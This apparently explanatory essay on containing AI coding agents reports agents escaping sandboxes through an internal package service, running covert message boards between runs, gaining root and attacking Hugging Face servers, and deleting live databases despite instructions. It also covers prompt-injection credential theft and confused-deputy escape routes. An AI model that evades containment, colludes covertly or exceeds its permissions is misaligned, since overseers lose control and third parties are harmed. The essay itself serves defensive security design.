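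The security start-up AIR disclosed such a flaw on 12 October, six weeks after the contest was due to close. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a flaw in network filtering that involves how servers validate certificates. An approved server could pass data to an unapproved one. The sandbox itself never contacted the second server, and everything looked normal from inside the firewall.

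The flaw had no fix when AIR published. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to repair it. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Hoffman knew of no attacks that had used the flaw but could not rule them out. He thought the flaw had existed for a long time.

A firewall can control which servers the sandbox connects to, but not what those servers do with the data they receive. In Cowork the approved service kept the data for the wrong customer, and here it could forward the data. Operators can enforce how approved servers behave only if they run those servers themselves.

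### The February 2026 test

Model-level defences might not have helped in Cowork, and Anthropic's internal test a month later suggests they can fail badly. In that test, a colleague ran a researcher's ready-made prompt, and Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have acted the same way. A better classifier might still detect that setup instructions rarely require sending credentials to a stranger, but acting on this would mean overruling the user.

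Either of two simpler rules would have stopped the theft. A file rule would have kept Claude from reading the credentials. An egress rule that allowed only the project's usual servers would have let Claude read them but blocked the connection to the outside address. Neither rule depends on the model's judgment, so both would produce the same result in all 25 runs, as long as the commands ran inside the sandbox.

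The egress rule has to be firm, however, but by default Claude Code lets the user or a classifier decide whether to allow each new domain. According to Anthropic, administrators can instead set a fixed list of allowed domains for sandboxed commands, though the list does not apply to Claude's built-in tool for fetching web pages.

Staff also shared the prompt on Slack to discuss the test, and somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack. The company added a marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

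### Why file and network limits need each other

Any file that a sandbox can read could leak to any party that can receive data from the sandbox. In the February test, the file rule would have made the credentials unreadable, and the egress rule would have stopped data from reaching the attacker. Leaks are impossible only if the sandbox can read no files or no one can receive data from it. Most coding tasks need some files and some network access, so the operator has to keep the numbers of readable files and recipients small.

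Having both file and network limits also protects against a mistake in one of them. In Cowork, D turned out to include every Anthropic customer, but the attacker could obtain only what was in the shared folder, because the file limits still held.

Network limits also depend on limits on writing, since a command could otherwise change a file that a program outside the sandbox later uses. Claude Code has a setting that turns off file isolation but keeps the network rules. Fixing the list of domains doesn't fully remove the danger, because the list applies only to commands inside the sandbox. A project's own settings can't turn off file isolation, because a downloaded project could then remove the protection against itself.

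Some tasks need private data, untrusted content and a network connection, and a single sandbox that allows all three remains vulnerable to prompt injection. Wang and Zheng propose splitting such a task into stages with different limits. One stage reads the untrusted content without network access, and another has network access but never receives that content. Data passes between stages only through pipes that the developer sets up. The developer still has to decide what may go through each pipe, using information-flow rules.

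### Credentials that never enter the sandbox

A rule about where a credential may go has to be right about every permitted server and every function on it. It also has to stay right for as long as the credential is valid, because someone who obtains a copy can use it from another machine long after the sandbox has gone. If the credential k never enters the sandbox, the operator gets a much stronger guarantee:

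*For every program p that runs inside: if nothing p receives depends on k, nothing p sends depends on k.*

The operator can ensure noninterference before the run starts by never giving the program the secret. A monitor cannot enforce noninterference exactly by observing a single run. Withholding the secret protects against even covert channels, since a program can't encode a secret it has never had.

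In Claude Code, a user can list credential files and environment variables (named values that programs inherit when they start) that sandboxed commands should not be able to read. The sandbox then blocks commands from opening the files and removes the variables before each command runs. This works if the task doesn't need the credentials.

If the task needs credentials, a proxy outside the sandbox can add them to outgoing requests. In Vercel's version, the program sends its request without the real key, and the firewall decrypts the request, adds the key and encrypts it again for the real server. The firewall adds the key only for the domain the operator configured, and can also require a particular path or method. With that restriction, generated code could submit results to a service without being able to read anything else there.

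This arrangement doesn't quite meet the formal guarantee, because the server's replies depend on whether the key is valid, and a badly designed service might repeat the key in an error message. Apart from these leaks, the agent can use the key but can't learn it. It can still misuse any request that the proxy permits, but only while the session lasts.

Some systems give the sandbox a weaker credential in place of the user's own. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a session token with narrower rights, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Git holds a limited credential that works only with the proxy, which checks the operation and then attaches the real credential.

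Sandboxes can also receive credentials from services around them. Besides the open name lookup, Hadad found that AgentCore's metadata service, which supplies microVMs with settings and credentials, did not require a session token. AWS has since fixed this. An operator who removes every key file from a sandbox should also check which internal services will supply credentials on request.

Finally, the proxy has to send the key to the right place. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) reports a flaw in the proxy that adds keys for Docker's microVM sandboxes. When a developer let a kit (a packaged agent configuration) use a key, Docker recorded which domains the developer had approved but did not check that record when it sent the key. An update to the kit could therefore redirect the key to an unapproved domain without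 prompting the developer again. The log showed an allowed connection but not that a key was sent over it.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw, CVE-2026-136998, and demonstrated it with a dummy key. Docker introduced it in September with the approval system and fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. Nobody has reported an attack that used it.

The real key never entered the sandbox, so the guarantee about programs inside it still held. The key could instead leak from the host, where a single proxy handles the keys for every sandbox on the machine. By default, those sandboxes also share the same stored keys. A stolen GitHub token would give a thief all the access the developer had granted it, which typically includes permission to change the developer's code. Developers can limit the damage by storing a token that works for only one repository and expires soon,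 since GitHub enforces those limits no matter who holds the token.

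## Trusted services and programs outside the sandbox

Docker's proxy could send a key to the wrong domain because it ran outside the sandbox and acted on settings from an updated kit. Similarly, many programs around a sandbox read files that the agent has written or answer its requests, and they act with rights that the agent lacks. An agent can therefore affect things far outside its sandbox without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

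### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given a compiler permission to write to any file in a system folder, because it stored its usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company kept its billing records in the same system folder, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

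Every component had followed its rules. Hardy considers several extra checks and finds a problem with each. The compiler can't refuse to write in other folders, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse the system folder either, since some users may have legitimate access to it. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added a sensitive file. The code was correct until the operators granted the licence. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

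Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having both its own rights and the user's, with no way to specify which to use for a particular write. Such a program is called a confused deputy. It has more authority than its caller, and the caller can get it to use that authority on the caller's behalf.

Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is capabilities, which are references that identify an object and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. Open file descriptors on Linux work in much the same way, so gVisor's Gofer can give the Sentry access to one file rather than the whole file system.

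### Deputies around a coding agent

Suppose the kernel perfectly enforces a rule that the agent may write only in the project folder. The agent writes a settings file there. Later the developer opens the project in an editor that runs outside the sandbox, and the editor reads the file and runs a command specified in it. The agent has chosen a command that runs with all the developer's rights, without breaking the rule.

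Let A be the set of effects that the sandbox's rules allow directly, such as writing a project file or requesting a package. For each program d outside the sandbox, let F_d(X) be the effects that d might produce in response to the effects in X. The agent's real reach is the smallest set R for which:

*A ⊆ R, and F_d(R) ⊆ R for every outside program d.*

The second condition applies repeatedly, because one program's output can be another's input. A sandbox limits A, but an operator trying to protect the computer cares about R. The trusted computing base for a rule about R includes every outside program that handles something from the sandbox.

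| Program outside the sandbox | What the agent can give it | What authority it adds | How an operator can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Requests for packages | Its own internet connection | Restrict which servers the mirror can contact |
| Editor or build tool | Settings and scripts in the project | The developer's rights | Make those files read-only for the agent, or run the tool in the sandbox too |
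| Local tool server | Tool calls | Access to files, databases or accounts | Give the server only the access that the task needs |
| Container-control socket | Requests to start containers | Often administrator rights on the host | Keep the socket out of the sandbox |
| Agent loop | Tool calls and command output | The user's rights and credentials | Treat everything from the sandbox as untrusted |

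*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven findings by the security company Pillar about the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because it judged the flaws hard to exploit.

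Google's reason was that an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing planted instructions. That requirement does make an attack harder, but developers often open strangers' projects.

Local tool servers are a harder choice because some are useful only outside the sandbox. Anthropic first ran Cowork's local MCP servers inside the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and broke when the virtual machine changed, and some needed to work with programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic moved them to the host and now treats them like any other software a user might install, with administrators deciding which to allow. The virtual machine does not limit what such a server does at the agent's request, so an administrator has to judge it by the most harmful thing it can do.

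The agent loop most resembles Hardy's compiler, because a planted instruction can prompt it to make a tool call with the user's authority. The instruction can also persist in a file that the loop loads in later sessions, as in the AGENTS.md attack that Bao and colleagues tested. Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents keep more of their context between sessions.

### Settings read before the user gave consent

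Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer would download a project to review a proposed change, and the project's settings file would contain an attacker's hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code asked the user whether to trust a new folder only after it had read the project's settings during startup, so the hook ran before the question appeared.

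The deputy here was Claude Code itself, an ordinary program with the developer's rights. The attack did not depend on deceiving the model, so better training or a classifier on the model's actions would not have prevented it.

Anthropic fixed all three flaws by delaying the reading and execution of project settings until the user accepts the trust prompt. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for local connections with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

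With the fix, a project's settings take effect only if the user consents, but the user still has to judge whether to trust the folder. Someone who has downloaded a project to review it will often accept the prompt before reading the settings, because they have to open the project to read it. A tool could avoid this by letting the user read a project without applying its settings.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

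The same problem occurred on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym and had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Two models took part in what followed: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the protections around them:

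- Each run had its own container, and the sandbox ran on a virtual machine.
- Network controls blocked direct connections to the internet.
- An internal package service, JFrog's Artifactory, let agents install software without contacting public servers.
- Monitoring tools looked for suspicious activity.

OpenAI had chosen an internal package service partly for security, because it reduced the sandboxes' direct contact with the outside. But the service had its own internet connection for fetching packages, and agents in many sandboxes could reach it.

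The agents first used the service to communicate. During a training run in May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They used shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. These credentials also allowed writing, so the first message board did not depend on a software flaw. Later in May, agents found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the service.

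By late June, agents had administrator access to the service. Their activity made it unavailable on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it. The company removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July. On 8 July, agents used other weaknesses in the service to reach the internet again and start a new message board.

On 9 July two agents independently gained root on the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. The second agent then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent reached the internet through the package service instead.

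Some agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have information about the test. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them along with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some of those servers were confused deputies too, because they processed data the agents had uploaded and had access to production credentials the agents lacked.

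#### Scale and detection

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. The three investigators estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

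OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share found the board. But once one agent had found it, any agent that could read about the discovery could use it too. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, independently of the others. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A test with a single agent would almost certainly miss a weakness that a large run is likely to expose.

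OpenAI had several earlier opportunities to stop the agents:

| Date | Warning sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed message board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
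| 5 July | Staff investigating the outage found that agents had administrator access to the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and testing resumed two days later |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the service | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The last alert came 54 days after agents first reached the internet through the package service. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The earlier delays were mostly failures of judgment and communication, because people had seen important evidence but had not stopped the runs.

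OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning, which did not cover these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is less informative about how those monitors would handle an unfamiliar attack.

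### Which guarantees failed

| What OpenAI wanted | What was meant to ensure it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can't take control of the machine hosting its sandbox | The sandbox boundary | It failed for two agents on 9 July |
| That machine can't connect directly to the internet | Outbound network controls | They refused an agent that had root |
| The package service uses the internet only to fetch packages | The service's own software | It failed in May and again in July |
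| Agents in separate runs can't communicate | Separate sandboxes, with no adequate rule inside the shared service | Agents left messages in the service |

The network control blocked the agent's direct connection to the internet even though the agent had full control of the machine. But OpenAI wanted to prevent any request from the machine from reaching the internet, and the rule covered only direct connections. On that attempt, a request still reached the internet without one. A rule against direct connections can be enforced without including the package service in the trusted computing base, but a rule against all requests cannot, because the service could send requests on the agent's behalf.

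A stronger sandbox boundary would not have closed this route. Agents had reached the internet through the package service on 8 July, the day before the first of the two gained root.

The separation between agents was never complete. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and put them in separate containers, but it also gave many of them write access to the same service. In Lampson's terms, the shared service was a storage channel. A precise rule would have been that nothing one run writes can affect what another reads. Anyone checking the package service against that rule in May would have found that its credentials let agents break it.

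Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, regards the incident as an ordinary failure to separate systems. The first message board supports this view, since it required only permissions that OpenAI had granted. The routes to the internet are more worrying, because agents kept finding previously unknown flaws in the service, and OpenAI's repairs in early July kept them off the internet for only a few days. An operator who expects such flaws to be rare may accept a shared service that would be far too dangerous if agents can find a new flaw every few weeks.

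### What OpenAI's changes would have prevented

On 20 July OpenAI began requiring a microVM for all work in this research environment, at first with no outbound network access. OpenAI also blocked the package service and later removed it from the environment. The longer-term design for high-risk or untrusted code has three main parts.

The code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Virtual machines might have kept the two agents from gaining root on the host on 9 July, although later tests showed that a capable agent can escape from them too. They would not have stopped agents from sending harmful requests to the package service, because those requests used a connection the sandbox was supposed to have.

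Virtual machines could have helped more if OpenAI had also used them to isolate the package service. On 19 July agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to get from one of the service's containers to the machine running it. They then gained administrator access to a whole cluster of OpenAI's machines. OpenAI now plans stronger isolation for software that a model's output could compromise, as well as for code that models write.

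Network isolation now has two separate layers, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. A second layer could have made a large difference at the package service. If the cluster had let the service contact only a few package registries, a flaw in the service would have let the agents reach only those registries rather than the whole internet, although they could still have misused any function that an allowed registry offered. The second layer would not have affected the direct connection attempted on 9 July, because the existing controls had already refused it. OpenAI's new rule forbids high-risk work from having "direct or transitive" internet access. "Transitive" covers requests that pass through another service, which the old restriction on direct connections did not cover.

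OpenAI also wants to prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits. A firewall is much less useful if an agent can gain the right to add routes around it. During the July attack on OpenAI's systems, agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points that could have exposed some internal machines to the internet.

The third change is to isolate, restrict or replace the services that sandboxes can still reach. Of the three changes, this would have done the most to prevent the incident. Without the package service, agents would have lost their main way out of the sandbox and their message board. They also could not have installed packages during a run, so OpenAI would have had to include the necessary software in each sandbox beforehand.

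Keeping the service but making it read-only would have been less effective. Wijk and colleagues found that agents first noticed one another through the package cache, which showed what others had fetched. A cache that stores packages on request lets one agent affect what another can see, even if neither can upload a file. An operator can close this channel by giving each run its own copy of a fixed collection of packages.

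OpenAI has since applied the same idea to web pages. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese news report, models in training now practise searching and browsing on saved pages. A saved page can't forward a request to another server. But the machines running the models still need some outside connections for performance data, logs and identity checks, so OpenAI can't disconnect them completely.

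Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that OpenAI suspended training for 11 days, until 1 October, after experimental models reached outside services through a flaw in name lookup. OpenAI tested its new limits by giving agents full control of a host in a copy of the environment, along with source code and configuration details. In one test, 凤凰网 reports, an agent reached the internet through a performance-data service that the firewall allowed, making that service a confused deputy like the package service.

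The agents in this test had much more help than an ordinary agent would, so the test doesn't show how often such an escape would happen. It does show that the new design still had an unsafe path when OpenAI tested it in a copy built for that purpose. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between isolated tasks among the red team's findings.

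In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra argues that this kind of hardening can't be the only answer, calling a sole focus on securing test environments a "losing battle" because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that in November OpenAI also said isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

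## Harm done with permitted actions

An agent can do harm even when every boundary holds. It can stay in its sandbox, contact only approved servers and have only the credentials its task needs, and still use those credentials to delete a database or push a change that harms the people who run the code. The kernel, the hypervisor and the proxy allow these actions because the operator's rules permit them.

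### Two runs with the same events

Suppose an online shop's code accepts a refund only if it is smaller than the price, which blocks full refunds. A developer asks an agent to fix the bug. In run A, the agent changes the condition to `refund <= price`. In run B, it changes the condition to `refund <= claim`, where `claim` is the amount the customer typed into the form, so customers can take as much money as they ask for.

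Both changes are the same length. The project's tests check only that a full refund goes through, so they pass in both runs, and the agent pushes its change to the shop's repository.

| Layer | Information available in both runs |
|---|---|
| Kernel | A process writes the same number of bytes to the same file, starts the same test runner and connects to the same server |
| Hypervisor | The guest writes to its virtual disk and sends packets to the same address |
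| Proxy that checks names | The sandbox opens an encrypted connection to the repository's server |
| Proxy that decrypts requests | The agent pushes to the permitted branch with the session's own credential |

A rule that uses only this information must allow both runs or refuse both, by the identical-events argument. The compressed pushes may differ by a few bytes, but that difference doesn't indicate which change is harmful.

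A decrypting proxy could also read the change, and the events would differ. But the rule would have to specify that a refund should depend on the price and not the claim, and nobody can write such a rule for every possible mistake in every project.

The developer can, however, make this mistake produce a different event. If a test requests more than the price and checks that the shop rejects the request, the test runner reports a failure in run B, and a rule that requires passing tests before a push will block the push. This works only if the agent cannot edit the test and somebody thought of the mistake beforehand.

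*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples that system call rules can't catch. An instruction planted in a tool's reply is well-formed data. An agent that writes a file based on a poisoned memory makes an ordinary write, and an agent that delegates work to another agent with too many rights sends an ordinary message.

### Deleting a database with a valid password

Deleting a database can be routine maintenance or a disaster, depending on whether anyone intended it. In both cases, the agent's machine opens the same connection and sends the same valid password.

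In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. He had given that instruction only in the conversation, and the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the database. The agent said the data could not be recovered, but a rollback restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones.

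Several similar cases occurred in 2026. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported in April that an agent in the code editor Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as PocketOS and says that the agent found a key in the code during a routine task, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the backups too.

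*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server.

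| Case | Permission the agent had | Narrower permission that would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Changing the live database | Access to a development copy only |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Reading a key that could delete the database and its backups | No access to the key, or a key that cannot delete |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Changing both test and live data | A credential that works only on the test database |
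| Television series, October 2026 | Deleting files on the production server | Read-only access to finished episodes |

The identical-events argument may not apply to the July 2026 case. Test and live databases usually have different addresses, so an egress rule that allowed only the test database could have stopped the agent without any judgment about its intent.

Narrow permissions are harder to arrange when the task is dangerous, such as changing the structure of a live database. The agent can write a script for the change and test it on a copy, and a person can apply the reviewed script to the live database. This takes longer, but the agent never needs the live password.

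Cyera, which sells data security products, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without any attacker. These cases show that the incidents above are not isolated, but a list of failures can't show how often agents fail.

### Limiting the damage without judging the action

An operator can limit the harm any action can do, whether or not the action was a mistake, most simply by giving the agent read-only access. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to live data. A read-only agent can't delete records, although it can still leak them.

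Rate limits give people time to notice damage and stop the agent. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged accident in which Claude Code deleted about 466 files a second. If a rule allows r deletions a minute and somebody stops the agent after t minutes, the agent can delete at most r × t files. With a limit of 100 a minute, it would have deleted about 172 files in 103 seconds, and deleting all 48,000 would have taken eight hours.

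A limit on an agent's actions has to measure how much harm they can do. One command can delete a whole database, so a limit on the number of commands would not have protected PocketOS. Similarly, capping the total amount an agent can pay out each day is more useful than capping the number of payments.

Snapshots limit data loss to whatever changed after the last snapshot. They work only if the agent can't delete them, so access to the snapshots needs a different credential from access to the data.

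Wang and Zheng describe how Sandlock can capture a command's file changes before they reach the real files. Its supervisor redirects writes to a separate folder. The command then reads the changed version of a file if there is one and the original otherwise. When the command finishes, the developer can commit the changes, discard them, or keep them for inspection. An alternative version captures the changes with a special file system, so the supervisor doesn't have to handle every file operation.

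Sandlock does not capture network effects. Wang and Zheng suggest that its proxy could hold outgoing web requests until the developer commits the work. This would work for a final upload, but not for a request whose reply the program needs before it can continue.

| Effect | What can reverse it | What may remain lost |
|---|---|---|
| A changed project file | Discarding captured writes | Nothing, if nobody has committed them |
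| Deleted database records | A snapshot the agent cannot reach | Changes made after the snapshot |
| Pushed code | A second change that removes it | Whatever the code did while it ran |
| A payment | A refund from the recipient | The money, if the recipient refuses |
| A revealed key | Replacing the key | Whatever a thief did with it first |
| A sent message | Nothing | Control over who reads and copies it |

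Somebody also has to notice the harm before it can be reversed. In run B, the tests pass, so a developer who relies on them will commit the change. Leaks are even harder to notice. Anthropic warns that after a planted instruction has led an agent to send out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### Splitting a task into stages

An operator can also split a task so that no stage combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent that follows an instruction planted in one stage then can't use another stage's permissions.

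Suppose a company wants an agent to answer suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices. Each email is untrusted, the company's accounts are private, and the reply goes to an outsider. The operator could divide the work like this:

| Stage | What it can access | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | The email only, with no network | An eight-digit invoice number |
| Look up the invoice | The accounts, with no network and no email | The invoice's status and the supplier's recorded address |
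| Send the reply | The mail server and the previous stage's output | A standard message to that address |

An attacker who sends a malicious email can still choose the invoice number, which carries at most log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 27 bits, but can't choose the recipient or request the rest of the accounts. Without the format check, the first stage could pass on a paragraph of instructions, and a language model in the next stage might follow them.

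Sandlock can enforce the limits on each stage, but Wang and Zheng caution that it can't check whether the developer has divided the task correctly.

Some tasks don't divide this way. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the tools the agent needs depend on the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence which tools it uses. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks succeeded most often on such open-ended tasks. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of them, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more precise tasks.

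### Progent's rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a separate set of rules for each request. A language model writes rules about tools and their arguments, such as "send Slack messages only to Alice". It writes the first set from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside content. Progent refuses any tool call that no rule allows.

The agent may need other tools as it learns more, so the model can propose a new set of rules. A solver, which is a program that decides logical formulas exactly, then compares the two sets. With A(P) for the tool calls that the rules P allow, Progent applies the new rules P′ automatically only if:

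*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

Any other change requires approval. A planted instruction may fool the model into proposing a new permission, but Progent won't add it without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both. The approver in these tests accepted every request, so the results show how well Progent works with a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

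Later tests by other researchers gave less uniform results. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found that no attacks succeeded against Progent, and that 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks were completed under attack. Ma and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the defence, and 7.7% of them succeeded against Progent with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Progent also lowered the task completion rate by up to 7 percentage points.

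The operator now has to trust whoever writes the rules and whoever approves changes to them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on the rules being correct and complete, and that hostile text may lead to an update that loosens them. The solver detects such an update, but this helps only if the approver rejects it.

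Rules about tool arguments work best when the tool is narrow, such as "send message". But a coding agent does much of its work through a shell, and a rule that allows the test command also allows whatever the tests run.

### CaMeL's fixed plans

Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context. CaMeL, a 2025 design, separates them with two models. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program that determines which tools the agent can call. The other model reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values to the program.

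An interpreter runs the program and, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the operator's policies use those records to allow or refuse it. A malicious email can change the summary that the program sends, but it can't add a recipient or tool call to an existing plan.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Ma and colleagues compared CaMeL with nine other defences and found it the most effective, but in their tests it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

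Newer models perform better under CaMeL's restrictions, but still complete fewer tasks than they do without them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points.

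Delegation also created a gap in CaMeL's protection. An agent could put text from a web page into its instructions to another agent, whose planning model then treated that text as the user's request. Every agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the system as a whole was not safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any such system with an untrusted tool if users can ask for suitably general tasks.

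Their remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner can't read the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and none with the separate channels. The separate channels reduced completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

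GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test even without CaMeL, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how much CaMeL adds for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

CaMeL's operator has to trust the planning model, the interpreter and the policies. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan runs, and a carelessly written plan may include a harmful branch.

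### FIDES and its labels

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent revise its plan during the task, and uses labels to decide which actions remain safe. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and list who may read it. Anything that the agent derives from untrusted data is also untrusted. If it combines a document that A, B and C may read with one that B, C and D may read, the readers of the result are:

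*{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}*

FIDES applies two main policies. It blocks a consequential action, such as a payment, if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. It also blocks data from being sent to anyone who isn't on the list of readers.

FIDES stores untrusted text in variables to keep the planner's context trusted. The planner can forward an email by naming its variable, without reading the contents. If its next step depends on whether the email requests a meeting, it can query a separate model for a yes-or-no answer. That one-bit answer is too small to contain a planted instruction.

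With GPT-4o, 152 attacks actually succeeded against an unprotected agent in AgentDojo, and none succeeded against FIDES. When Costa and colleagues turned off FIDES's policy checks but kept its variables, 21 attacks succeeded, so the variables alone did not prevent every attack.

The protection had a high cost in completed tasks:

| Type of task | Unprotected agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
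| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking failures were intended, because when a user asks an agent to follow the payment instructions in an untrusted file, the file has to influence the payment. FIDES did better with a stronger reasoning model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1.

FIDES depends on correct labels, and the test made labelling easier than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that an attack in AgentDojo used. A real operator doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, and a single wrong label can let an attacker's instruction through. The operator also has to trust the user, the planner and the tools. Even with correct labels, FIDES blocks only direct flows of data, so the order of the agent's tool calls can still reveal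 something about a secret.

### Two successors from 2026

Prudentia, which Microsoft researchers built on FIDES, gives the planner information about the policies so that it can look for a plan that satisfies them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also let the agent ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

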